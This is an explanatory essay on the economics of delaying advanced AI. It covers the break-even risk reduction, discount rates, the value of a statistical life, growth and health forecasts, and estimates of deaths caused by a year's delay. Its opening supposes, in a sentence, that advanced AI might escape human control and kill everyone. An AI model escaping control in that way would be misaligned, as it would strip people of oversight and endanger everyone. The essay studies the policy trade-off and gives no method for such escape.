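# The size of AI's benefits and what a year of delay would cost

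## What it means to put a price on a year of delay

In the debate over whether to slow down AI, "advanced AI" means systems that could do most of the intellectual work people now do, including scientific research. People who expect such systems tend to expect large benefits from them, such as faster economic growth, cures for diseases, and perhaps much longer lives. Many of these people also think the systems might escape human control and kill everyone. A delay could give researchers time to make AI safer, but it would also postpone the benefits. Economists and philosophers have tried to estimate how much people would lose if the benefits came later, and their estimates differ by many orders of magnitude.

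One argument against delay counts the people who would die in the meantime. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) estimates that disease, ageing and other causes kill 170,000 people a day, and argues that AI far beyond human ability could cure the diseases and reverse the ageing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. Accelerationists, who want development to go faster, speak of an "invisible graveyard" of people whom quicker progress would have saved. Tristan Harris describes that argument in the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, but questions whether AI could deliver the cures.

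The other side counts the loss from a catastrophe, which would include everyone alive and, on many views, all the generations that might have followed. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that nobody can predict such distant effects well enough to justify devastating harm in the coming decades.

Kelsey Piper accepts that delaying AI would lead to deaths, but she still favours delay. In *The costs of caution*, she writes that about 150,000 people die each day and that sufficiently advanced medicine could prevent nearly all of those deaths. She thinks hastening AI may give her grandparents, who are in their nineties, their best chance of living more than a few more years. She would slow down anyway, because the catastrophe she fears would be irreversible. She does not say how many deaths from delay would be too many.

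### A year late, or never

The cost of a year's delay is the value lost if a given AI capability arrives one year later than it otherwise would. The chance of catastrophe is assumed to be the same whenever the capability arrives, so any safety gained during the delay is a separate benefit to weigh against the cost. People still live through the year of delay at present incomes and death rates, so the loss is only the difference between that year and the same year with AI, plus whatever those who die during the delay would have gone on to enjoy.

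Some of the best-known calculations answer another question, which is whether having AI at all is better than never having it. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI kills everyone at the moment of its introduction with probability δ, and otherwise raises human welfare from U₀ to U₁. Adopting it is worthwhile as long as (1 − δ)U₁ exceeds U₀. The highest δ that passes this test is the risk cutoff:

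δ* = 1 − U₀/U₁

Bostrom's simplest model has the same form, with years of life in place of welfare. People have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, so the cutoff is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

That figure does not show whether to launch this year or next, so a high risk cutoff is not an argument against a pause. The choice depends on how much a year of safety work would lower the risk. Suppose the risk is 50% today and a year of work would bring it down to 40%. On Bostrom's life expectancies, launching today gives people 700 years on average. If they wait, about 2.5% of them die during the year and the rest face better odds, for an average of about 820 years. Both options are far better than never launching, but waiting is better, even though 50% is well below the cutoff. If the year of work lowered the risk only to 49.5%, waiting would give about 690 years,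 and launching at once would be better.

Bostrom and Jones both recognize this. After considering the choice between now and never, Bostrom turns to the choice of date, which he likens to a heart patient deciding when to have dangerous surgery. Jones says in his conclusion that it may be best to delay AI until its risk can fall no further, and that calculations like his apply from then on. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will come and asks how much of national income should go into making it safer.

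### Death rates and discount rates

The mortality hazard is the probability per year that a living person dies. Modellers often keep it constant, because expected remaining life is then one divided by the hazard. A hazard of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, means 40 expected years. Jones assumes 1% a year, which means 100 expected years, and considers an AI that halves the hazard, which raises this to 200. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of roughly 0.07% a year. Someone who kept that rate permanently would expect to live about 1,400 more years, which is where Bostrom's figure comes from.

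The real risk of death rises with age, so assuming a constant hazard matters when the delay is short. With a hazard of 1/40 a year, 2.5% of people die in the first year of waiting. The actual share is about 0.75%, based on 170,000 deaths a day in a world population of a little over 8 billion. The constant hazard gets average remaining life right but puts too many deaths in the early years, so it overstates deaths during a one-year delay by a factor of about three.

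Discounting gives a benefit less weight the later it comes. At 3% a year, a benefit ten years away counts about 74% as much as the same benefit today, and one a hundred years away counts about 5% as much. Bostrom uses the discount rate only for pure time preference, which means caring less about something merely because it comes later. His models account separately for the chance of dying before the benefit arrives.

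With a constant hazard, the hazard and the discount rate add up. At a 3% discount rate, 40 expected years are worth 1/(0.025 + 0.03), or about 18 undiscounted years, and the 1,400 expected years are worth about 33. A life 35 times as long is then less than twice as valuable, so much can depend on a discount rate that many readers would pass over. Jones also subtracts the birth rate, since his sums include people born later. His baseline effective discount rate is 2% a year, half of it mortality.

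### What extra consumption is worth

Faster growth is worth something only so far as the extra consumption improves people's lives, and a second car improves a life less than the first one did. Economists usually describe this with CRRA utility (the letters stand for constant relative risk aversion), in which one number, gamma (γ), sets how fast extra consumption loses value. Each doubling of a person's consumption cuts the worth of one more dollar to a half if γ is 1, to a quarter if γ is 2 and to an eighth if γ is 3. Jones writes the utility of a year lived at consumption c as

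u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

or, when γ is exactly 1, as ū + log c. Being dead has a utility of zero, and the constant ū sets how much better than death a year of life is.

When γ exceeds 1, the second term is negative and shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, so utility approaches ū but never exceeds it. Economists call this bounded utility. In Jones's calibration for γ = 2, with today's American consumption counted as 1, the upper limit ū is 7 and a year of life today has a utility of 6. Doubling consumption raises that to 6.5, and a tenfold rise takes it to 6.9. Log utility with the same starting point has no upper limit, and a tenfold rise in consumption takes it to 8.3.

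Bostrom applies the same kind of function to length of life. He measures life in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which are years weighted by quality, so two years at half quality make one QALY. With a γ of 0.26, which he takes from the health-economics literature, a life 35 times as long counts as about 14 times as valuable before any discounting.

### Lives and money

To add lost consumption to lost lives, a modeller needs an exchange rate between them, usually the value of a statistical life (VSL). This is the amount people give up for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one life. In *Mortality Risk Valuation*, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the VSL is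 $10 million. The EPA stresses that this is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

Both of Jones's papers use about $10 million as the figure for US policy, but that is now on the low side. The EPA's default is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which analysts must update to the year of their study. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) uses $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The practice of valuing lives in dollars is also in dispute. According to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), the EPA announced in January 2026 that it would stop putting dollar values on the health benefits of cutting air pollution while it considered other methods. The agency's reason was that the dollar figures had conveyed too much certainty.

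Jones derives the value of a year of life from the VSL. A 40-year-old American might live 40 more years, and $10 million spread over 40 years is $250,000 a year. He puts annual consumption at about $40,000 a person, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. The ratio is still about six with 2023 figures, using the $56,000 for consumption in Jones's 2025 paper and the Department of Transportation's VSL of $13.2 million. With that consumption and a $10 million VSL, it would be about 4.5. These figures are American averages, and in Jones's model the ratio rises with consumption whenever γ is 1 or more, so poorer people would accept a larger risk of death for the same proportional gain in living standards.

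The VSL is least reliable for large risks, which matter most in this debate. It comes from choices about small risks, and the EPA's rules change a person's risk of death by at most about 1 in 1,000 a year. The 2025 paper applies it to a 1% risk and finds that avoiding the risk is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head. At the same rate, avoiding a 50% risk would be worth $5 million, which hardly anyone could pay. For risks that large, the comparison has to rest on the utility function, with the VSL used only to set its starting point.

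### The break-even risk reduction

The break-even risk reduction is how far a year's delay must lower extinction risk, in percentage points, to be as good as going ahead now. Suppose a successful outcome is worth 100 if it arrives on time and 99 if it arrives a year late, and extinction is worth nothing. With a 10% risk of extinction, going ahead now is worth 90 on average. Waiting is worth 99 times the new chance of success, so that chance must rise from 90% to about 90.9% for waiting to be worth the same. The year therefore has to remove about 0.9 percentage points of risk.

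As a rule of thumb, a year of delay that reduces the value of success by 1% must cut the risk of failure by about one percentage point to be worthwhile. The rule is most accurate when the risk is small. If the risk starts at 50%, half a point is enough, because there is only a 50% chance that there will be any benefits to postpone.

A risk reduction stated in percentage points doesn't show how hard it is to achieve, because that depends on the starting risk. To be worthwhile, a year of delay must remove about one-eleventh of the danger if the risk starts at 10%, but half if it starts at 2%. Two people who agree on the cost of a delay can therefore disagree about whether to delay because one of them thinks AI is more dangerous.

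### What the estimates vary

The 1% in the toy case is an assumption. Real estimates build it up from several inputs:

- How fast the economy would grow with AI and without it, and how far AI would lower the mortality hazard.
- The discount rate, and the γ that sets how quickly extra consumption or extra years of life lose value.
- Whose interests count. On the person-affecting view, which Bostrom adopts, only people who already exist count in the choice. On the impersonal view, possible future people count as well.
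- The pass-through, meaning the share of a year's slowdown in AI development that shows up as later benefits to people. If a year's pause in the laboratories holds up new medicines by six months, because clinical trials would have taken up the other six anyway, the pass-through is 50%.
- The adaptation time, in which workers, firms and institutions adjust to a technology before its full effect arrives. If a fast transition leaves them too little of it, part of what a delay costs comes back as a smoother change.

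The calculation also assumes a probability that advanced AI causes extinction and an amount by which a year of delay would lower it. Opinions on the probability vary widely. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, and the means were above 10%. The effect of delay on the risk is even harder to estimate, but calculating the break-even figure doesn't require that estimate. The break-even figure is how much a year of delay would have to lower the risk to be worthwhile, and readers can compare it with how much they think a pause would lower it.

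## How much growth and health AI is forecast to bring

Forecasts of economic growth with AI range from almost no change in the current rate to more than 30% a year. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, which doubles it every 35 years. At 5% it would double every 14 years, at 10% about every seven, and at 30% in less than three. Health forecasts also vary widely. Some people expect American life expectancy to rise by a few years by 2100, while others think AI could double the human lifespan within about a decade of becoming powerful enough. Much of the disagreement is about whether some essential work will stay slow after AI has taken over the rest.

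### What the LEAP panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters", who have strong records of predicting events (FRI, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The tenth wave ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026 and asked about the benefits of AI. FRI published the results in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

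Most of the forecasts are conditional. Panellists assume either slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030, then forecast an outcome such as life expectancy in 2100. FRI's *Introducing LEAP* describes slow progress as a scenario in which AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which uses a similar survey, describes rapid progress as one in which AI outperforms people at many cognitive and physical tasks.

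Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expects them to kill 1.65 million in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Many panellists doubted that new drugs from AI would reduce these deaths much in the near term, because the deaths persist where people are poor and health systems are weak. Several thought AI might help more by making those places richer. The three diseases cause only about 4% of the 62 million deaths a year that Bostrom's daily figure implies, so they are a small part of the possible gain.

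American life expectancy is now 79 years, about 13 years more than in 1946. The median expert expects it to reach 85 by 2100 under slow progress and 95 under rapid progress. These figures are for period life expectancy, the age a newborn would reach on average if that year's death rates never changed. Many panellists thought the gains would depend on income. Some pointed to Monaco and San Marino, where people already live longer, and argued that Americans could gain years just by catching up.

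Advanced economies have grown by about 2% a year for the past two decades. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects 5% growth in 2050 and gives a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%, the rate Jones assumed in *The A.I. Dilemma*. For developing economies the median forecast is close to 6%, about the same as in the 2000s and somewhat above 2025's 4.4%. Panellists who expected little extra growth there argued that AI would close off the usual route out of poverty, in which workers move from low- to high-productivity jobs. They also thought that robots could bring manufacturing back to rich countries.

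The panel expects hardly any change in how people rate their lives. Gallup asks people around the world to score their lives from 0 to 10, and the average in 2025 was 5.44. Most of the median forecasts for 2040 are between 5.5 and 5.6, whatever the pace of AI progress, and none is above 6.1. Panellists noted that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the COVID-19 pandemic had changed the score much. Large improvements may not change it much either, so the flat forecast is weak evidence that they would be worth little.

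FRI also asked how much American chatbot users would need to be paid to give up AI for a month. The median forecast for the average user was about $450 in 2026, and $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid. Panellists with high forecasts expected a minority of heavy users to raise the average. GDP leaves out most of this benefit because it measures what people pay for a service rather than what they would accept to lose it. But the $450 is the value of AI that people already have, so delaying more advanced systems would not take it away.

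Economists think the rapid-progress scenario is unlikely. Karger and colleagues surveyed academic economists, staff at AI companies, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, economists give rapid progress a 14% chance and moderate progress, in which AI can run semi-autonomous research laboratories, a 47% chance. The median respondent in every group expected annual US growth of 2.5%. Government agencies and private firms typically forecast 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

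LEAP's own probabilities for the scenarios are harder to interpret. FRI first reported that experts gave slow progress a 28% chance, but agreed to correct this after a reader objected that the figure could only be the chance that slow progress would be the best match of the three scenarios. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) quotes the question, which asks what percentage of panellists will choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The 28% is therefore a forecast of the share of panellists who will choose slow progress, which is different from the probability that progress will be slow.

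A median also doesn't show how unsure the panellists are. A one-in-ten chance of 10% growth, for example, can greatly raise the average benefit while leaving the median at 5%. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues find that about half of the variation in the forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. They add that most of the forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies predict.

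### The low estimates of 2024

The best-known low estimate is from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who calculated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade, as Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* This kind of estimate is the share of the economy's work that AI can profitably do, multiplied by the saving on that work. For example, if AI cut costs by a quarter on 4% of the work, the economy would gain about 1%. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's data choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year. After ten years, the economy would be at most about 1% larger than without AI by Acemoglu's estimate, and about 7% larger by theirs.

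These two estimates differ mostly because they assume different numbers of tasks that AI can help with and different savings on each. Both cover a single decade, and neither is much use for judging systems that could do most intellectual work, because each takes the share of work that AI can do as an input.

### How growth could explode

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, say the odds of widespread automation and then explosive growth by 2100 are "about even". By explosive growth they mean world output rising more than 30% above its previous peak within a year. They argue that a growing economy can use its output to build more machines, but the number of workers depends on population. If AI could do the workers' jobs, the economy could use its output to expand its workforce too.

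Growth would then speed up because a larger economy also produces more new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as

Y = A·K^β

where A is the level of technology and K is the stock of capital, which now includes AI workers. The exponent β sets how much output rises when K rises. Technology improves with spending on research, I, but each improvement is harder to find than the last:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−φ)·I^λ

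Growth accelerates if λ/φ + β is greater than 1. An earlier estimate puts λ/φ at about 0.32 for the US economy, so β has to be more than 0.68. This means that doubling all the machines and AI workers has to raise output by more than about 60%. If doubling them also doubles output, β is 1, and an economy ten times as large grows about twice as fast.

Even without new ideas, the number of AI workers could grow very quickly if they were cheap. Using a rough estimate that the human brain does 10^15 operations a second, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that hardware to match it would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. At that cost, their model produces growth of more than 30% a year if people save at least 20% of their income, which Western countries have done in the past. The result depends heavily on the estimate for the brain. If the brain does ten times as much computation, people would have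 to save everything they earn. But computing prices were halving about every two and a half years, which would cut them tenfold in a little over eight years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots.

A burst of automation could also produce explosive growth for a while without changing the long-run rate. Suppose AI makes 90% of tasks almost free, and all the people and machines that did them move to the other 10%. Under a moderate assumption about how well tasks can replace one another, output rises a hundredfold. Growth would exceed 30% a year only if this happened within about 18 years. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this the weakest of their arguments, because nobody knows how many tasks will be hard to automate or how long the change would take.

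They also consider several reasons why growth might not explode. Land and energy will eventually run short, but the sunlight that reaches the Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people use, and cities cover only about 1% of habitable land, so they conclude that the economy has room to grow about a hundredfold. Regulation could slow AI down, but they expect governments to struggle to maintain limits on something so valuable, and point to England's failure to keep its industrial machinery from getting abroad between the 1780s and the 1840s. Automation might also take a very long time, and a 10,000-fold rise in output spread over 80 years would mean growth of only about 12% a year. They judge each of these obstacles unlikely to prevent explosive growth, but warn that they are applying their models far beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

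The economist Anton Korinek reviewed the theory with Philip Trammell in 2020. They found models in which growth speeds up moderately and others in which output becomes infinite in finite time. Jones and Tonetti list a 2025 paper by Korinek, Tom Davidson and two others among those that highlight the possibility of explosive growth when AI automates both research and the production of goods.

### Why the slowest tasks could limit growth

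Automating most of the economy may raise growth surprisingly little if the remaining work is slow to improve. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, trace this idea to William Baumol's "cost disease": as some industries become more productive, essential work that is hard to improve takes up more of the economy and holds back its growth. Economists also call such work a "weak link". For example, an orchestra would still need players even if its instruments and sheet music were free.

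How much weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti assume that σ is below 1, so that every task is essential. If AI did tasks that now make up a share s of GDP infinitely well, and nothing else changed, GDP would be multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP, so with σ at 0.5, infinite software would raise GDP by about 2%. Cognitive work might be a third of GDP. Doing all of it infinitely well would raise GDP by only 18% with σ at 0.3, the value they prefer. GDP would rise by 50% with σ at 0.5 and more than triple with σ at 0.75. The version that Jones published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* gives 19% rather than 18%, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026).

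These gains are small partly because Jones and Tonetti keep output from the remaining tasks fixed, so the people AI replaces do no other work. If a third of the economy's resources could switch to the remaining work and do it equally well, output there would rise by half and GDP by about 78% instead of 19%. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that resources do switch, and this accounts for a factor of ten in their hundredfold example. The truth is probably between these two assumptions, since an accountant who loses her job to AI would need time to retrain as an electrician.

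Jones and Tonetti simulate growth over time, letting people and machines move between tasks. In one simulation, automation continues much as it has since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been if growth had stayed constant. In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. That simulation starts from growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate, so it describes an economy that has already changed.

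If some tasks always need people, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. Doing 95% of tasks infinitely well would make output only about 3.6 times as large, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3. If automation continues at its past pace, however, growth over the next 75 years looks the same whether AI eventually takes over every task or leaves 3% of them to people.

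The 150-year record of 2% growth is some of the best evidence for weak links. Growth did not speed up even though electricity, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in that time and computers became far more powerful. Conversable Economist quotes Jones's observation that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Jones also raises the possibility that growth would have slowed without these inventions, and that AI may only keep it at 2% for a while longer. The record is weaker evidence about AI that could do every job, because earlier machines always left plenty of essential work for people.

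The simulations are less reliable than the historical record. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks industries had automated in each period, and they label their numbers preliminary. In the March draft, the fast simulation has growth of 9.6% in 2040. Jones's May 2026 slides for his talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future* give 13%. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a critical response to the paper, argues that even 13% is too low and that growth will be at least 30% by then, because automation will happen sooner than Jones is willing to consider. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) also attributes the disagreement between economists and AI developers largely to how seriously they take weak links.

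Both sides agree that the last tasks matter most. Erdil and Besiroglu find that automating tasks at a steady rate produces slow growth at first and very fast growth at the end, and Jones and Tonetti find that growth explodes only after AI has removed the final weak links. They disagree about when that will happen, and whether it will happen at all. In the abstract of a paper with the same title as his talk, Jones adds that weak links could delay the benefits and bring the dangers closer, since damage to a single link can cause great harm. An AI that is superhuman only at programming would do little for most of the economy, but could still help someone hack into a bank or a virology laboratory.

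### A century of medicine in ten years

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made the most ambitious health forecast. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicted that powerful AI would achieve the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years. He counts those years from the point when AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work for days or weeks on its own. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed, designing experiments and directing laboratories as well as analysing data.

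Amodei argues that biology advances mainly through a few broad discoveries, such as gene editing and mRNA vaccines. He thinks these come about once a year and account for more than half of all progress in the field, and that AI could make them at least ten times as often. The same few researchers tend to make them, which suggests that discoveries are limited more by talent than by equipment or luck. Many could also have come sooner. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria for 25 years before anyone used it to edit genes.

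He limits his estimate to ten times because cells grow and animals age at their own pace, and some experiments can't begin until others have finished. He is "very skeptical" that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year. He allows about a year for testing each drug, reasoning that very effective treatments need smaller trials and get approved faster.

If Amodei is right, doctors will be able to prevent or treat nearly all infectious diseases, prevent Alzheimer's and cut deaths from cancer by 95% or more. People might live to 150. He admits that these forecasts don't rest on any rigorous method. To support the one for cancer, he notes that death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, but at that pace they would fall by 87% in a century and take nearly 150 years to fall by 95%. For lifespan, he notes that life expectancy almost doubled in the 20th century. He acknowledges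 that this happened mostly because fewer children died, so doubling it again would require slowing ageing.

The LEAP panel's rapid scenario, which puts American life expectancy at 95 in 2100, is far more modest. The two are closer on infectious disease, because Amodei also thinks that poverty and inequality will decide whether the cures reach everyone. But his hopes for poor countries are much higher. He describes, as a possible goal, "a dream scenario" in which the developing world grows by 20% a year, in a passage quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering. The LEAP median for developing economies is less than a third of that. Amodei explains in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that the whole of the earlier one assumes people bring the dangers of AI under control.

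### From forecasts to a year's delay

LEAP's forecasts for slower and faster AI progress differ by ten years of life expectancy, or more than a million deaths a year, but deliberately slowing AI would not necessarily cause a loss of that size. A forecast conditional on slow progress describes a world in which progress turns out to be slow, and that world may differ in other ways too. Suppose a panellist thinks progress will be slow only if a war cuts off the supply of computer chips. Her forecast for slow progress will include the damage from the war, which a deliberate pause would not cause. In its report on the previous wave, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute claims only to "partially identify" the extra risk from rapid progress.

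AI is still useful in the slow scenario and could become much more capable after 2030, so the ten-year gap in life expectancy can't be the full value of having AI. *A major flaw* objects that even this scenario assumes something close to human-level AI by 2030. That claim seems too strong, since factory robots in the scenario can do only repetitive work that needs little adaptability.

Even if AI caused the whole gap in life expectancy, a year's delay would reduce the gap by only a small part. Suppose the gap grows steadily from zero in 2030 to ten years in 2100. If the benefits of rapid progress all came one year later, life expectancy in 2100 would be about seven weeks lower.

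On Amodei's forecast, a year's delay would do far more harm while the change was under way. If life expectancy rose steadily from about 80 to 150 over ten years, the delay would leave it about seven years lower for most of that decade. Life expectancy would still reach 150, but a year later. By then the lasting loss would fall mainly on the people who had died because the cures came a year late.

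## Counting the deaths in a year of delay

Estimates of how many people would die because cures came a year late usually start from the number who die now. Kelsey Piper, in an essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence, uses 150,000 deaths a day, or about 55 million a year. Bostrom uses 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year.

Both figures match United Nations estimates, but for different years. In the UN series that Statistics Times (2025) reproduces, about 150,000 people a day died in 2012 and about 171,000 in 2024. The UN projects 174,000 deaths a day for 2026, or 63.6 million a year, so Piper's figure is now about 14% too low and Bostrom's about 2% too low. The numbers since 2023 are projections, and Our World in Data's *Death rate* (2024) lists the next UN update as expected in July 2027.

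The UN expects 80 million deaths in 2040 and 92 million in 2050. People will be healthier at any given age, but *Burden of disease scenarios for 204 countries and territories* forecasts more deaths, mostly because populations are growing and ageing. A delay can add deaths only from the date when the cures would otherwise have arrived, since people who die before then would have died with or without it. If the cures were due in 2040, the deaths at stake in a one-year delay would be that year's 80 million.

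All the deaths in a year can be attributed to a one-year delay in AI only if AI makes nearly every cause of death preventable, the cures reach everyone at once, and the delay postpones all of this by exactly a year.

### Which deaths AI could prevent

Piper argues that AI could prevent these deaths by making up for a shortage of researchers. She writes that the world has only tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers, and that they leave many useful problems untouched. Once AI can do their work, companies could run hundreds of millions of copies, each better than the best human scientist. That would put more than a thousand times as much effort into the main causes of death. She thinks anyone who expected a cure for cancer in 2200 should see a good chance of getting it within years of such AI arriving.

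A thousand times the effort may not bring a thousand times the progress. One commenter on the essay pointed out that scientists designed the COVID-19 vaccines very quickly but that testing, making and distributing them took much longer. Another replied that if the AI arrived in 2035 and trials took several years, people might still have the cancer cure in 2040 instead of 2200.

Even if AI succeeded completely, nearly 6 million people a year would still die at the 0.07% annual death rate that Bostrom assumes after AI. AI would therefore prevent about 58 million of this year's 63.6 million deaths. Bostrom takes the rate from healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. Most deaths in that group have external causes such as accidents, which better medicine does less to prevent. He considers the assumption conservative because AI could make accidents rarer too.

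A large share of the 58 million depends on what AI can do about ageing. According to World Health Organization (WHO) estimates in *Public health round-up*, noncommunicable diseases such as heart disease, cancer and diabetes caused 74% of deaths in 2023, up from 58% in 2000. An earlier WHO report put them at 41 million deaths a year, 17 million of them before the age of 70, as The News International's *Non-communicable diseases cause 74pc of global deaths* describes. Those figures imply roughly this division:

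| Deaths | Number a year | What preventing them would take |
|---|---|---|
| Noncommunicable disease, age 70 and over | 24 million | Slowing or reversing ageing |
| Noncommunicable disease, under 70 | 17 million | Better prevention and treatment of particular diseases |
| Infections, deaths around birth, injuries and other causes | 14 million | Treatment that reaches poor patients, and safer surroundings |

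An 85-year-old whose cancer is cured may soon die of heart disease or a stroke. Without a way to slow ageing, cures for particular diseases would give most people in the top row only a few more years. The division is also approximate, because most deaths worldwide go unregistered or have no usable record of their cause, according to WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026).

### Who would get the cures

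Many people die of diseases that doctors can already treat. Tuberculosis, for example, killed 1.23 million people in 2024, according to Metaculus' *Frontiers Disease Prevention Report 2026* (2026). Asterisk's *Forecast* notes that funding for tuberculosis control more than doubled between 2001 and 2005, while deaths fell from 2.6 million a year to 2.3 million. WHO estimates that treatment saved 41 million lives between 2010 and 2023. New science would also help, because the only approved vaccine is over a century old and gives limited protection to the adolescents and adults who spread most of the disease.

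Access to care is improving slowly. WHO's index of health coverage rose from 68 to 71 between 2015 and 2023, and in 2022 the cost of care left 1.6 billion people in poverty or pushed them into it. One of Piper's commenters asked why companies that owned advanced AI would treat people who can't afford existing cures. Piper expects economic progress to make medicine affordable for them, so her case for preventing these deaths depends on growth in poor countries as well as on discoveries.

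Governments could also prevent many deaths without advanced AI. Down To Earth's *Non-communicable diseases surge* reports that researchers attribute nearly half of all death and disability to risks that people can change, such as high blood sugar and excess weight. *What if halving premature deaths was a new reality?* describes the Lancet Commission on Investing in Health's plan to halve, by 2050, the chance of dying before 70. The health-statistics institute IHME (2024) forecasts that global life expectancy will rise by 4.6 years between 2022 and 2050 if present trends continue.

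Such deaths can be left out of the deaths attributed to delay only if governments really would prevent them. Suppose a country could stop most of its malaria deaths with bed nets but never buys enough. If AI would have brought a vaccine that people there actually received, delaying AI would still cause the deaths that the vaccine would have prevented.

### When the cures arrive

A gradual rollout spreads out the deaths from a delay without necessarily reducing their number. Suppose AI could eventually prevent 60 million deaths a year, and that each year for ten years its cures reach another tenth of the people who need them. If the whole rollout starts a year late, about 6 million more people die in each of those ten years. That adds up to 60 million, the same as if the cures had reached everyone at once but a year late. The total is lower if the cures never reach some people, or if the rollout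 slips by less than a year.

It would slip by less than a year if the pass-through were below 100%, for example because a pause exempted AI built specifically for medicine. A pass-through of 50% would halve the number of deaths.

A rough estimate multiplies the three conditions together:

extra deaths = D × a × r × p

Here D is the number of deaths a year around the time the cures would arrive, a is the share of those deaths that AI could prevent, r is the share of the people concerned whom the cures eventually reach, and p is the pass-through. Using this year's figure for D and setting all three shares to 100% gives 63.6 million. If AI could prevent half of deaths, the cures reached 80% of the people concerned and the pass-through were 50%, the result would be about 13 million. These shares are only illustrative, but none is extreme, and together they reduce the total by four-fifths.

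### Three diseases in 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel forecast deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 under rapid and slow AI progress. Its median forecasts for the two scenarios differ by about 1.1 million deaths a year, roughly a fiftieth of Bostrom's 62 million.

That figure compares two different futures, but it can be used to estimate the deaths from a year's delay. Suppose AI causes the whole gap, and the gap grows by 55,000 a year, from zero in 2030 to 1.1 million in 2050. If the benefits came a year late, 55,000 more people would die in each of those 20 years, for a total of 1.1 million by 2050. If AI causes only part of the gap, the total is lower.

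Even so, 1.1 million is probably too low for all causes of death, since the three diseases cause only about 4% of deaths. The same panel expects Americans, very few of whom die of these diseases, to live ten years longer in 2100 if progress is rapid. But it would be a mistake to multiply 1.1 million by 25 to cover the other 96%, because clinics and money could prevent many deaths from malaria, while preventing most deaths from dementia will take discoveries that nobody has made.

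The 62 million figure is too high for a different reason. It assumes that AI succeeds against every cause of death, including ageing, and that everyone benefits. The choice between the two figures greatly changes how much a pause would have to reduce the risk of extinction. If every death counts equally and only people now alive matter, a delay that leads to 62 million deaths must lower that risk by about 0.75 percentage points to break even. A delay that leads to 1.1 million deaths must lower it by only about 0.013 points, or one chance in 7,500. Both thresholds would be somewhat lower if the risk were high, because the cures would be less likely to arrive at all.

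### Deaths and years of life

Counting deaths gives a three-year-old and a ninety-year-old the same weight. Health statisticians often count years of life lost instead. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (Naghavi, Kyu and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the deaths at each age by the number of years that people of that age could expect to live under a common standard. According to Down To Earth, the average age at death in 2023 was about 80 for women and 74 for men in rich countries, but only 37 and 35 in sub-Saharan Africa.

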